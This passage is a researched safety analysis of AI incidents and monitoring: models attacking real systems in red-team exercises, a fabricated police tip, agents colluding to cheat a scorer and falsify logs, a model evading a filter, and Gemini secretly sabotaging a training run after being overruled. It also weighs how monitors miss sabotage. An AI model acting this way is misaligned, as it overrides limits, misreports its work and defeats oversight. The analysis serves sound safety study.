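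Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking and logs of agents that work for other agents. They also included records of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. A filter then selected the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

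The two steps were necessary because the incidents occurred in only seven of 481 million runs. If the Claude reviewer had wrongly flagged even one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, staff would have had to read about 9,200 false alarms.

The search found nothing else, which is good evidence that Anthropic had few other break-ins of this kind but much weaker evidence about other misbehaviour. It recovered all four known incidents, which rules out a very bad search but not a moderately bad one. If the chances were independent, a search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would catch all four about 6% of the time, and one with an 80% chance would do so about 41% of the time. The four cases were also similar, since they came from the same partner and the same kind of exercise, so finding one makes it less surprising that the search found the rest. And because the first step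 looked for internet access, it would have discarded a transcript in which an agent destroyed something on a closed network.

The behaviour can be rare across all 481 million runs and still be common where it is possible, because nearly all of those runs lacked the combination of an offensive task, an obstacle and an open connection. When the UK institute deliberately left the connection open in its test, Mythos 5 overstepped in 21% of runs.

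### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

On July 30 Anthropic blamed the incidents more on how the tests were set up and run than on misaligned models. Claude had been wrongly told that it was offline, and in its written reasoning it regularly described the internet as part of the simulation. By this account, the intrusions were mostly honest mistakes.

By September 9 Anthropic had revised its explanation, and it now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment as well as to the faulty setup. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep working at a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was Claude's own statements about them.

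A model that writes "this is a simulation" before each attack may have made an innocent mistake, or it may be settling on whatever description lets it continue. Anthropic's researchers tried to work out which was happening, mainly in the Mythos 5 run, which had 1,881 actions.

Fresh copies of Mythos 5 first reviewed the results of the model's actions, one at a time and without context, and judged 79% of them to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly described only three results (about 1%) that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

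This comparison probably makes the bias look larger than it was. The fresh copies did not have a prompt stating that there was no internet access, which even an unbiased model would give some weight. The researchers also asked the copies whether each result looked real, whereas the original model would have had to consider this without being asked.

The resampling experiments are more convincing. The researchers returned to a chosen point in the run, edited the evidence and let the model continue many times. When they did this just before the model committed to uploading the package, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. This makes it hard to argue that the model went ahead only because it thought nobody could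 get hurt.

When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This is evidence that the model was not indifferent to whether its victims were real. It is better described as needing near-proof that they were real before it would stop, even though it would carry on after a few weak clues that they were not.

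The model's own progress seems to have made it less likely to recognise that its actions might affect real systems. Researchers paused the run at many points and asked whether they might. Shortly after deciding to upload the package, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers. By action 250 that had fallen to about 15%, even though the evidence of a real network kept growing. When the researchers inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but 40% of the time if three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model incidents.

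These findings do not prove deliberate deception. The researchers found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It admitted possible harm more often when told that no operator would read its answer (27% against 13%), but they do not consider this a large effect. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, they found only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state. They relied heavily on language models to grade the answers, so the comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

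Opus 4.7, by contrast, accepted that the company was real but assumed that it must be part of the exercise because it had the right name, and almost never questioned this. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. The research model had spent a long time checking whether its surroundings were real before concluding that it was inside a full replica of the internet. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the transcript in which this model had decided to stop, it continued the attack in most cases, although the July account treated that decision as an encouraging sign.

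Anthropic could not find a single root cause in training, but it now believes that dropping a few training exercises was a mistake and probably made the model more misaligned. In these exercises, a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and the only rewarded response was to accept failure. Anthropic had made one version of Mythos 5 with the exercises and one without. It released the version without them because staff found it much more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider set of such exercises scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

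Newer models took severely harmful actions less often in a simulated exercise that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one such action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are likely to be higher than in a fixed test, because the simulation used an automated tester that tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models also did harm only when they had correctly described their surroundings, or the people in them, as fake.

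Anthropic has also changed how it phrases its instructions, and now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a wrong network setting gives the model internet access, the old wording is a false statement that the model can reason about, while the new wording still prohibits access.

### A false tip to the police

All four incidents began with a request to attack something. In October, Anthropic reported milder cases from its evaluations and internal use, several of which began with requests that seemed harmless.

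The company had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18 the model came to a page where police ask the public for information about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It filled in and submitted the form, saying that it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene. The model had made up the sighting, and the site gave no description of a perpetrator.

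Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions told Claude Haiku not to open accounts or log in to them, buy anything, give out personal data or make destructive submissions, but did not mention forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample content and was not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, since it left the name and contact fields blank and had nothing to gain. The model may not have understood that real detectives could read its sample, so the failure may partly be one of ability. But a person given the same job would know not to invent evidence in a murder case, even without being told.

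The harm was small because the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, but detection took 72 days. Anthropic found the submission on September 28, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in Bot Mutiny. The police learned of the tip only when the company told them in October, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports their criticism of the two-month delay.

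Analysing requests would not have shortened the delay, because the request was to try out some webpages and would have read the same if Claude had tested the search box on a recipe site. The police could not have traced the tip to Anthropic either, because an anonymous false tip looks like any other. Only the transcript connected the request to the tip, and someone had to examine what the model had submitted and where.

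In most of the other October cases, the model met an obstacle and worked around it. One model needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis, could not reach it, and exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. Another was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project and got data from a state agency's database without paying the fee. Others used link-shortening services to get around limits on their webpage-fetching tool. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact and considers them much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

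The unpaid fee is close to misuse, because the researcher wanted the data and would have benefited from getting it free. If the researcher had noticed and said nothing, or had asked the model to avoid the fee again the following week, it would be hard to call this an accident caused by the model. An analyst could see that in a transcript, but only by reading past the query.

Anthropic calls working around restrictions in this way "persistence". The payroll agent hit a permission error, Opus 4.7 and the research model could not reach their targets, and the agents in October met fees and blocked tools. An analyst could therefore search logs for runs in which the model hit an obstacle and finished the task anyway, without knowing what harm to expect. Many of the results would be good problem-solving, so someone would still have to judge whether each workaround was allowed. The search would also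 miss the police tip, because Haiku met no obstacle.

### Misconduct among many agents

In each of Anthropic's four incidents, a model acted alone, but OpenAI's agents worked together when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined that break-in for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after working on OpenAI's premises for six days.

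On July 8 OpenAI started a series of tests with tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation and break into a piece of software by using a specified weakness. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness did not allow a break-in. Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat. Some noticed that they shared a software repository with other agents and turned it into a message board.

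Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. By July 13, about 1,200 had taken part and posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents often recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked another company mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the secret they were supposed to capture, but they thought the scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained it improperly. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never built that check. If so, the agents could have cheated successfully days earlier, and the attack was partly an attempt to learn how to get past a check that did not exist.

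They also divided the labour. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent out about 10% of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work traceable to the coordinator. Some agents risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the rest.

The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to have AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, read much of the material. Some communication was missing from their data. The agents under investigation also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts examined contained successful falsifications, all small. These problems affect the exact counts and the classification of messages more than the main finding, because the message board records what the agents told one another.

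Methods of cheating spread through the board. On the first evening, many messages were questions and requests, but over time agents mostly shared information and ideas. Wijk and colleagues found that most of these concerned ways to cheat. Agents sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the secret for their own task, because they thought seeing it would get them disqualified. A newcomer could therefore learn a method it might never have found alone, along with advice on how to use it.

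Tests on single agents can therefore badly underestimate how often agents in a group will misbehave. Suppose that 2% of agents cheat when they work alone, but 40% of agents with the same model and instructions cheat after reading about a promising cheat on the board. Someone who had tested only single agents would expect about 20 of 1,000 agents to cheat. If half of the 1,000 read the board, about 210 would.

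An analyst should examine the whole group of transcripts. The café names from the previous section left no trace in any single conversation. In the Hugging Face case, many transcripts contained open misconduct that a good monitor could have flagged one by one. But an agent that spoils its own score to see how the scorer reacts looks merely incompetent until the analyst finds the agents that asked for the result. A single message passing on information can look like helpful teamwork. When one agent falsifies its record, an analyst may be able to expose it by comparing that record with what other agents received.

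The choice of unit also affects the remedy. A reviewer who treats 700 flagged transcripts as 700 separate failures might conclude that the model needs retraining. If most of the agents joined because of what they read on the board, closing it would have prevented many of the failures at once. Retraining may still be necessary, since the agents chose to join, but it takes much longer than closing the board.

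The analyst needs to group agents by contact: which agents read whose messages, which files they shared, and in what order. Ordinary logs of a shared server may record this even when no agent mentions it. Grouping transcripts by similarity, as Clio does, would not be enough. Tens of thousands of agents had nearly the same request, so a cluster based on requests would mix the attackers with agents that never saw the board.

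### Would misuse classifiers have been enough?

Tools for catching malicious users seem able to catch this kind of harm too. Anthropic ran the transcripts of the three main incidents through the classifiers that stop customers from using its newer models for cyberattacks, and the classifiers would have blocked every one.

Part of this success was unrelated to the model's misbehaviour. The classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, while processing the instructions, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. They would have blocked the model just as quickly if it had stayed inside the simulation. In the previous section's terms, their output does not register the hazard, because it is the same with or without the harm.

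Anthropic therefore also tested the classifiers on the models' actions alone. Each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session. This much better result shows that the classifiers can detect an attack without seeing a request for one. Yet many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the public internet, when it was still doing what the testers wanted, so the classifiers were detecting hacking but not its move to the wrong target.

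That may not matter for prevention, since the classifiers would have protected the affected companies if they had been running. But Anthropic could not have run these tests with the classifiers on, because they would have blocked the legitimate work along with the harm. The same problem arises outside Anthropic, where some early-access partners receive models with reduced safeguards for defensive security work.

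A classifier built for misuse can thus catch harm that originates with the model if three conditions hold. The harmful act must resemble something on the classifier's list, the classifier must read the model's actions as well as the user's request, and ordinary work in that setting must rarely look the same, because too many false alarms would make the classifier impractical to leave on. An agent that started breaking into a bank while booking flights would meet all three conditions. The payroll agent is a less clear case. Logging in with a password from an old file might look like an intrusion, but system administrators do it every day, and the manager asked the agent to delete old files.

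The false police tip would not meet those criteria, because a real witness might write the same words. Whether the tip is harmful depends on whether there was a witness. Anthropic has also studied simulated cases in which an agent alters records, hides a code change, mislabels a transcript or coaches a person to act on its behalf. People routinely edit records and relabel data, and a list of forbidden subjects would not separate the honest edits from the dishonest ones.

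This recklessness also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave its models tasks in software engineering, data work and system maintenance that they could complete only by crossing the boundary of their sandbox, the closed environment in which they run. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. A classifier for cyberattacks would not flag the requests themselves, though it might flag the attempts to cross the boundary.

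To judge these cases, a classifier has to compare the action with what the user allowed. Suppose two agents run the same command to delete a payroll backup, but the manager has told only one of them that there is a copy in another building. A classifier can tell the careful agent from the reckless one only by reading the conversation. Anthropic tested two tools that attempt this comparison. The classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode" checks each proposed action before it happens and blocks those that could be dangerous or that the user would not expect. An offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, including the model's reasoning, and looks mainly for sabotage and extreme recklessness.

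| Incident | Misuse classifiers | Auto mode | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 66% of actions | Flagged about 1% of actions, or about 50% with the model's reasoning removed |
| Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 55% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Research model | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 7% of actions | Flagged it, but probably only because the model wrote that it had done harm |

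Auto mode did badly on the research model, perhaps because that run closely resembled an ordinary exercise, which the classifier was instructed to allow. The classifier was checking for the right thing but could not distinguish permitted targets from forbidden ones.

The offline monitor's results are more worrying. Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat the systems as simulated, as it had apparently led the model to do. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged that run. For the research model, removing the reasoning would have made the monitor miss the problem, because it had flagged only the model's own admission and nothing in its actions. A developer could run the monitor on every transcript both with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either check raised a flag. On these figures, that would have caught all three incidents, but it would require a second pass and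 produce more false alarms.

Anthropic has since built monitors that detect and immediately block attempts to escape a test environment, and it says they reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. It has also built tools that blocked every case in the October report when it tried them. But it designed the monitors and tools after it knew what had gone wrong. A tool that stops models from sending forms to outside websites would have prevented the false police tip. Before July, the people who wrote Haiku's instructions had listed five kinds of action to avoid, but had not thought to include sending such forms.

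## Sabotage and what an absence of alerts proves

Claude never tried to hide its four break-ins, so Anthropic found the evidence once it searched the right transcripts. A model trying to harm its own developer might leave much less evidence.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Sabotage is harmful autonomous action by a model against the systems, research or decisions of the organisation using it. The report considered only misaligned actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. The payroll agent damaged its user's systems, but a lost backup is far less serious than the harm the report covered.

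The pilot's definition leaves out sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), invented facts, and programs that only return the answers their tests expect. Bowman and colleagues single out sabotage because the danger emerges as models become more capable and is hard to respond to without preparation. Loss of control is a narrower idea. They expect it to result from sabotage, but sabotage could also cause a catastrophe in other ways.

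Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an agent to tidy up the program that scores a safety test. The agent changes one line so that a dangerous model will pass, and reports that it has tidied up the program. Looking for patterns in the logs is unlikely to expose this, partly because the agent needs to do it only once and clustering relies on many similar cases. Clio is poor at finding rare events for the same reason.

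The agent may also conceal what it did. With most faults, more cases leave more traces, so an analyst can estimate the number of cases from the number of traces. This method fails if the agent hides its conduct, because fewer traces could mean either less sabotage or better hiding.

Some sabotage would consist of many small acts. The first danger on the pilot's list is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which a model does slightly worse work than it could across a large amount of safety research. Each result would look like a lack of ability. A developer could compare the model's success on safety research with its success on other work of equal difficulty, but would first have to establish which tasks are equally difficult.

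A model has its best opportunities for sabotage during internal deployment, when its developer uses it for the company's own work. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), the company's staff used Claude Mythos Preview before any customer had it. They used it for research, model training, security and the safeguards on released products, in some cases with little human involvement. It could not manage access permissions, but it had the opportunity to do most of the harmful things Anthropic was worried about.

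An agent in that position could tamper with the data that trains the next model, so the harm might first appear in a different system. Outsiders are also less likely to notice, because an unreleased model has no customers to complain about it. The public learns only what the company chooses to disclose or what the law requires it to.

### Five months of monitoring at OpenAI

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time, which checked for misconduct using everything an agent had seen, done and written in its reasoning. It covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and the more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes.

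Over five months and tens of millions of runs, the monitor raised no alerts at the highest severity and about 1,000 of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. OpenAI did find agents that worked around restrictions, tried to upload files to the public internet, or wrote messages designed to manipulate the user's side of the conversation as if it were another AI system. The company thought these agents were too eager to finish their tasks and saw no sign of aims beyond them. Apart from tests, it had found no sabotage or sandbagging.

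The moderate alerts are useful evidence about the more common kinds of misconduct. The absence of alerts at the highest level is harder to interpret, though in a simple case one can calculate what it implies.

### How much zero alerts can rule out

Let p be the probability that any one run contains sabotage, and let s be the share of sabotage that the monitor catches. The probability of an alert in one run is then sp, and the probability of no alerts in n independent runs is (1 − sp)ⁿ. When sp is small, this is close to e^(−spn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, there is only a 5% chance of seeing no alerts when spn = 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate of sabotage is therefore

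p ≈ 3/(sn).

If the monitor catches everything, s is 1 and the bound is 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. OpenAI's "tens of millions" of runs allow for a round figure of n = 10 million:

| Share of sabotage caught (s) | Upper bound on the rate | Expected acts in 10 million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 in 10 million | 3 |
| 0.1 | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 0.001 | 3 in 10,000 | 3,000 |
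| 0 | No bound | Any number |

Even in the top row, the result is consistent with an average of three acts of sabotage per 10 million runs. That rate would be excellent for ordinary software bugs, but it is less reassuring if a single altered safety test can lead a company to release a dangerous model.

The rows below it matter more, because nobody knows s. OpenAI's monitor caught every case that employees had reported independently, and others. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so their reports tend to cover the most conspicuous cases. A developer can also plant sabotage and count how often the monitor catches it, but this measures s only for the kinds of sabotage its staff can imagine and carry out. In April 2026 Anthropic corrected its account of one such exercise to make clear that staff had attacked one key component of its training monitor, not the whole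 system.

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of planted cases but misses every case of some other kind that nobody has thought of. If the two kinds are equally common, s is 0.45 and the bound is still only about 7 in 10 million. But if all real sabotage is of the second kind, s is 0 and 10 million runs without an alert give no bound at all. The developer cannot learn from the planted cases how common each kind is. A model trying to avoid detection would also favour the kinds of sabotage that the monitor catches least often.

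The severity scale also affects s. If the monitor classifies a sabotaged test as careless coding of moderate severity, the test is added to the thousand moderate alerts, and the count at the highest level stays at zero. Coverage has a smaller effect on average, but the unwatched 0.1% of 10 million runs is still 10,000 runs. OpenAI said the uncovered traffic came mainly from custom-built and local set-ups, which may differ from the rest in important ways.

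The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but they all use the same few models. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model would sabotage work on its successor at every opportunity. If it had no such opportunity in any of the 10 million runs, the chance is still 2% after the monitor has checked them all.

Now suppose that 50 runs did offer an opportunity for sabotage, and the monitor had an even chance of catching it each time. If those chances were independent, a saboteur would escape all 50 times with a probability of about one in a quadrillion, so the absence of alerts would all but rule one out. But the monitor may have a single blind spot that applies to all 50 runs. If the chance of such a blind spot is even, and the monitor always catches sabotage without it, a saboteur escapes every time with probability one half. The absence of alerts then lowers the 2% only to about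 1%, as it would after a single run. Running several monitors helps if their weaknesses differ. OpenAI uses several, including older models, though models from one company may well share some weaknesses.

Runs also stop being independent when agents influence one another, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face four months later. Those agents were taking part in a security evaluation, so a clean record in everyday coding would have been a poor predictor of their behaviour.

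OpenAI's result rules out frequent sabotage that a strong model can recognise from the full record. This is valuable because a company that did not monitor its agents could not rule out even that. But the result supports a precise rate of 3 in 10 million only under assumptions about s and independence that cannot be tested from the alerts alone.

### Why less visible misconduct may not mean less misconduct

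A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning works best if the agent writes down what it is doing. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes how training can change whether an agent does this, in a passage that Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect what a model wrote in its reasoning. To see the effect, the company analysed a small training run that was not part of Gemini 4 Argon or any other released model.

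During that run, words about cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that tend to accompany cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An analyst who searched the reasoning only for words about cheating would have reported a great improvement.

As a rough illustration, suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and left 112 unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, it would take 1,260 at the end and leave about 459 unmentioned, roughly four times as many. The 26% is the rise in signs of shortcuts in the solutions, so the true rise in shortcuts could be higher or lower. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty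 had taught the model to stop mentioning them.

These shortcuts were not sabotage. Training can make a record less informative by rewarding the model for leaving things out, even if the model does not intend to hide anything. Something similar may have affected the 2025 pilot. Anthropic disclosed that training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which the assessment partly relied on. The company moved away from this kind of training in later models.

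Written reasoning can also misdescribe an action. IT之家's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that Anthropic told a Mythos 5 agent to get data from a public webpage but forbade it to use the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt, the agent got past the filter while describing its actions as a harmless connection test. A tool that translates the model's internal activity into words showed that the agent was deliberately looking for a way round the restriction. Anthropic could check the agent's description against its internal activity in this case, but it would have needed a reason to do so.

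*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a UK AI Security Institute study (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

### Testing models in simulated deployments

If ordinary work rarely gives a model the opportunity for sabotage, a developer can create one in a simulated deployment. Researchers give the model a job, tools and a fictional workplace, and observe what it does. They know what the right result should be and control who watches, and nobody gets hurt if the model behaves badly.

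In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave each of 12 models the role of an agent on a fictional research team at an AI company. The team wants to remove internal representations from a model during training, including some that let the model report on itself. The agent has already objected out of concern for that model's welfare. The project lead has heard the objection twice, made a final decision and restricted the agent's right to post in the discussion channel. The training run is due to start that evening.

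In one transcript, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro concludes that its colleagues would only restart the run if it cancelled it, so it secretly replaces the data for the intervention with zeros. The run then finishes normally but changes nothing, and Gemini reports success. It admits what it did only when the project lead asks directly about unapproved changes. Without those questions, the team would have released a model that it wrongly believed it had altered. If Gemini had refused, the team would at least have known that it disagreed.

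Each model went through the scenario 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid this from the team in 11. Kimi K2.6, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid one intervention. The other ten models hid none in 200 runs, but most of them often interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 runs, for instance by pausing the experiment and telling the team.

The rule of three applies to these results too. If a model showed no hidden sabotage in 20 runs, the 95% upper bound on its rate of hidden sabotage is about 14%, even in this one scenario. Pooling all 200 runs would lower the bound to 1.5%, but only if the ten models had the same underlying rate, and their rates of open interference suggest that they differ widely. It is therefore easier to show by simulation that a model can behave in a certain way than to rule that behavior out.

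The rates are also hard to carry over to real workplaces. Lynch and colleagues set out to find failures and adjusted this scenario while testing it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Other models might have failed in a different scenario. Gemini may also have suspected that the situation was unreal, since it wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that this might be an evaluation. It hid its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. That difference is too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

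Evidence of such an effect is stronger in a newer model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when an opening line said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if a developer's own tests are as easy to recognise as this one was with the added line, they could understate the rate of misconduct about fivefold.

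In the same experiments, peralice skimmed some runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating, and at first thought the grader was wrong because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers the model claimed to use differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. A person checking alerts can therefore lower s by dismissing a correct alert.

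### How risk reports make the case

Since neither logs nor simulations are enough alone, a developer can combine evidence from both in a risk report. The developer bases its argument on propensity (would the model attempt sabotage?), opportunity (what can it access?) and safeguards (would anyone stop it in time?). In its April 2026 report, Anthropic reduces this to two steps that must both happen for the model to cause harm. The model must attempt a harmful action, and the attempt must succeed. Anthropic assesses the model's alignment for the first step and its own monitoring and security for the second.

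The two steps are not fully independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model has a hidden harmful aim, and the safeguards stop 95% of the attacks that staff plant. Multiplying 2% by 5% gives a risk of 0.1%. But a model that had concealed such an aim through months of testing would probably also be better than the staff at getting past the safeguards. If they stopped only half of its attempts, the risk would be 1%, ten times as high. The calculation needs the safeguards' failure rate against a model with a hidden aim, but a developer has no such model to test.

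The 2025 pilot avoided much of this problem because Opus 4 was not very capable. Anthropic argued that the model was unreliable on complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not dependably hide its reasoning, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. In one test, researchers gave it an innocent main task and a harmful secret one. When it could reason at length before acting, it was completely unable to keep the secret task out of its reasoning. Anthropic was not confident that it had drawn out the model's full abilities, but the result agreed with what staff saw in everyday use.

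Anthropic rated the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". It was more reassured about long plans, which would require the model to avoid detection throughout, than about one-off actions. It was least able to rule out that the model might leak company secrets to harm its developer, though this danger was also the least directly connected to catastrophe. The company gave no numerical estimate of the risk because its staff could not agree on one.

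A team inside Anthropic and another at METR reviewed the pilot, with access to evidence that the public version left out. Both agreed with the rating but had doubts about parts of the argument and the evidence. Bowman and colleagues largely accepted the criticisms and substantially revised their account of the threats during the process.

By April 2026, the argument that models lacked the ability to carry out sabotage had become much weaker. Mythos Preview could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. Anthropic called it the best-aligned model it had released, yet rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". A better-aligned model can still pose more risk if it is more capable and people give it more to do unsupervised.

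The April report also treated the absence of warning signs of a consistent harmful aim in earlier models as some evidence about their successor, Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a larger step up in ability than previous releases. The report also described how a misaligned model could do nothing noticeable for many months after release because it judges that getting caught is too risky. Good behaviour in important work would not be enough to show that such a model was safe. Anthropic thought this scenario very unlikely for earlier models, since they would probably have made revealing mistakes first.

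In April, Anthropic knew that Mythos Preview was willing to do things it should not in order to finish difficult tasks, and judged that this did not significantly raise the risk of serious harm. It did not yet know about the January break-in by an early version of Opus 4.6, so its "very low" rating rested partly on an absence of known incidents, even though a record of one was already in storage.

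In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2. The company raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change to the recent security incidents and adds that staff were already using Model 2 heavily for their own work. IT之家 reports that the company's stated reason was greater overall uncertainty. These explanations are compatible, because the break-ins gave new evidence of how far known faults could go rather than revealing a secret plan against Anthropic. Anthropic later said that it had described both faults, biased reasoning and recklessness, in documents about earlier models.

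Two of the August argument's eight main claims are that models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if the second claim were false. Most of the reassurance about this worst case therefore comes from the belief that the model is not secretly misaligned, which is the belief alerts are least able to test. Anthropic says the main ways it could be wrong are that models may hide better or recognise tests more often than it thinks, and that their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they grow.

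An episode in the same report shows that it can be hard to notice when a model has stopped cooperating. Anthropic had several agents look for training data that could make a model misaligned but that human reviewers would probably not flag. According to IT之家, a supervisor noticed after three days that the work was going more slowly than expected. One agent had written in a shared notepad that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others had followed its example and refused to continue. Anyone who read the notepad could see the refusal. If the agents had kept quiet and just worked badly, the slow progress would have been the only clue, and the supervisor could easily have blamed it on a difficult task.

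METR reviewed two parts of the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the risk that AI could speed up AI research dangerously. For this review, METR had a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement also matters for sabotage, because the more research a company hands over to its models, the more opportunities they have for sabotage and the less of the work people are likely to check.

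The reviewers of the section on misalignment had much less information. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but they could not search the transcripts for sabotage that its monitors had missed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR expects different terms in future.

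## Classifiers that look for harm to well-meaning users

Usage logs can reveal harm even when no user is malicious, because people who rely on a chatbot for advice often tell it what they believe, whom they trust and what they plan to do next. A model that sabotages its developer, by contrast, may hide what it does. Developers can search the logs for signs of harm to users, not just for what users wanted. Sharma and colleagues did this with Clio in January 2026, in the first large-scale study of this kind.

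### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call *situational disempowerment*. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs about reality, make value judgements that do not reflect their own values, or act against those values. A conversation is disempowering if it moves someone in any of these directions.

Anthropic gives the example of a person deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead them about their suitability for other roles (reality distortion). It might lead them to value pay and titles over the creative work they care about (value judgement distortion). Or it might draft a cover letter with little about what motivates them, and they might send it unchanged (action distortion).

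Disempowerment is a narrower concept than loss of ability. Sharma and colleagues point out that someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but has not been disempowered. Deferring to somebody is not disempowering in itself either.

An analyst can rarely see a person's real values in a transcript, so the study mainly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. A doctor, for example, controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about the illness, which creates that potential even if the doctor always acts as the patient would wish. Similarly, someone who has Claude write every message to their partner gets a high rating for potential action distortion, even if each message is exactly what they wanted to say.

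### From 1.5 million conversations to 110,233

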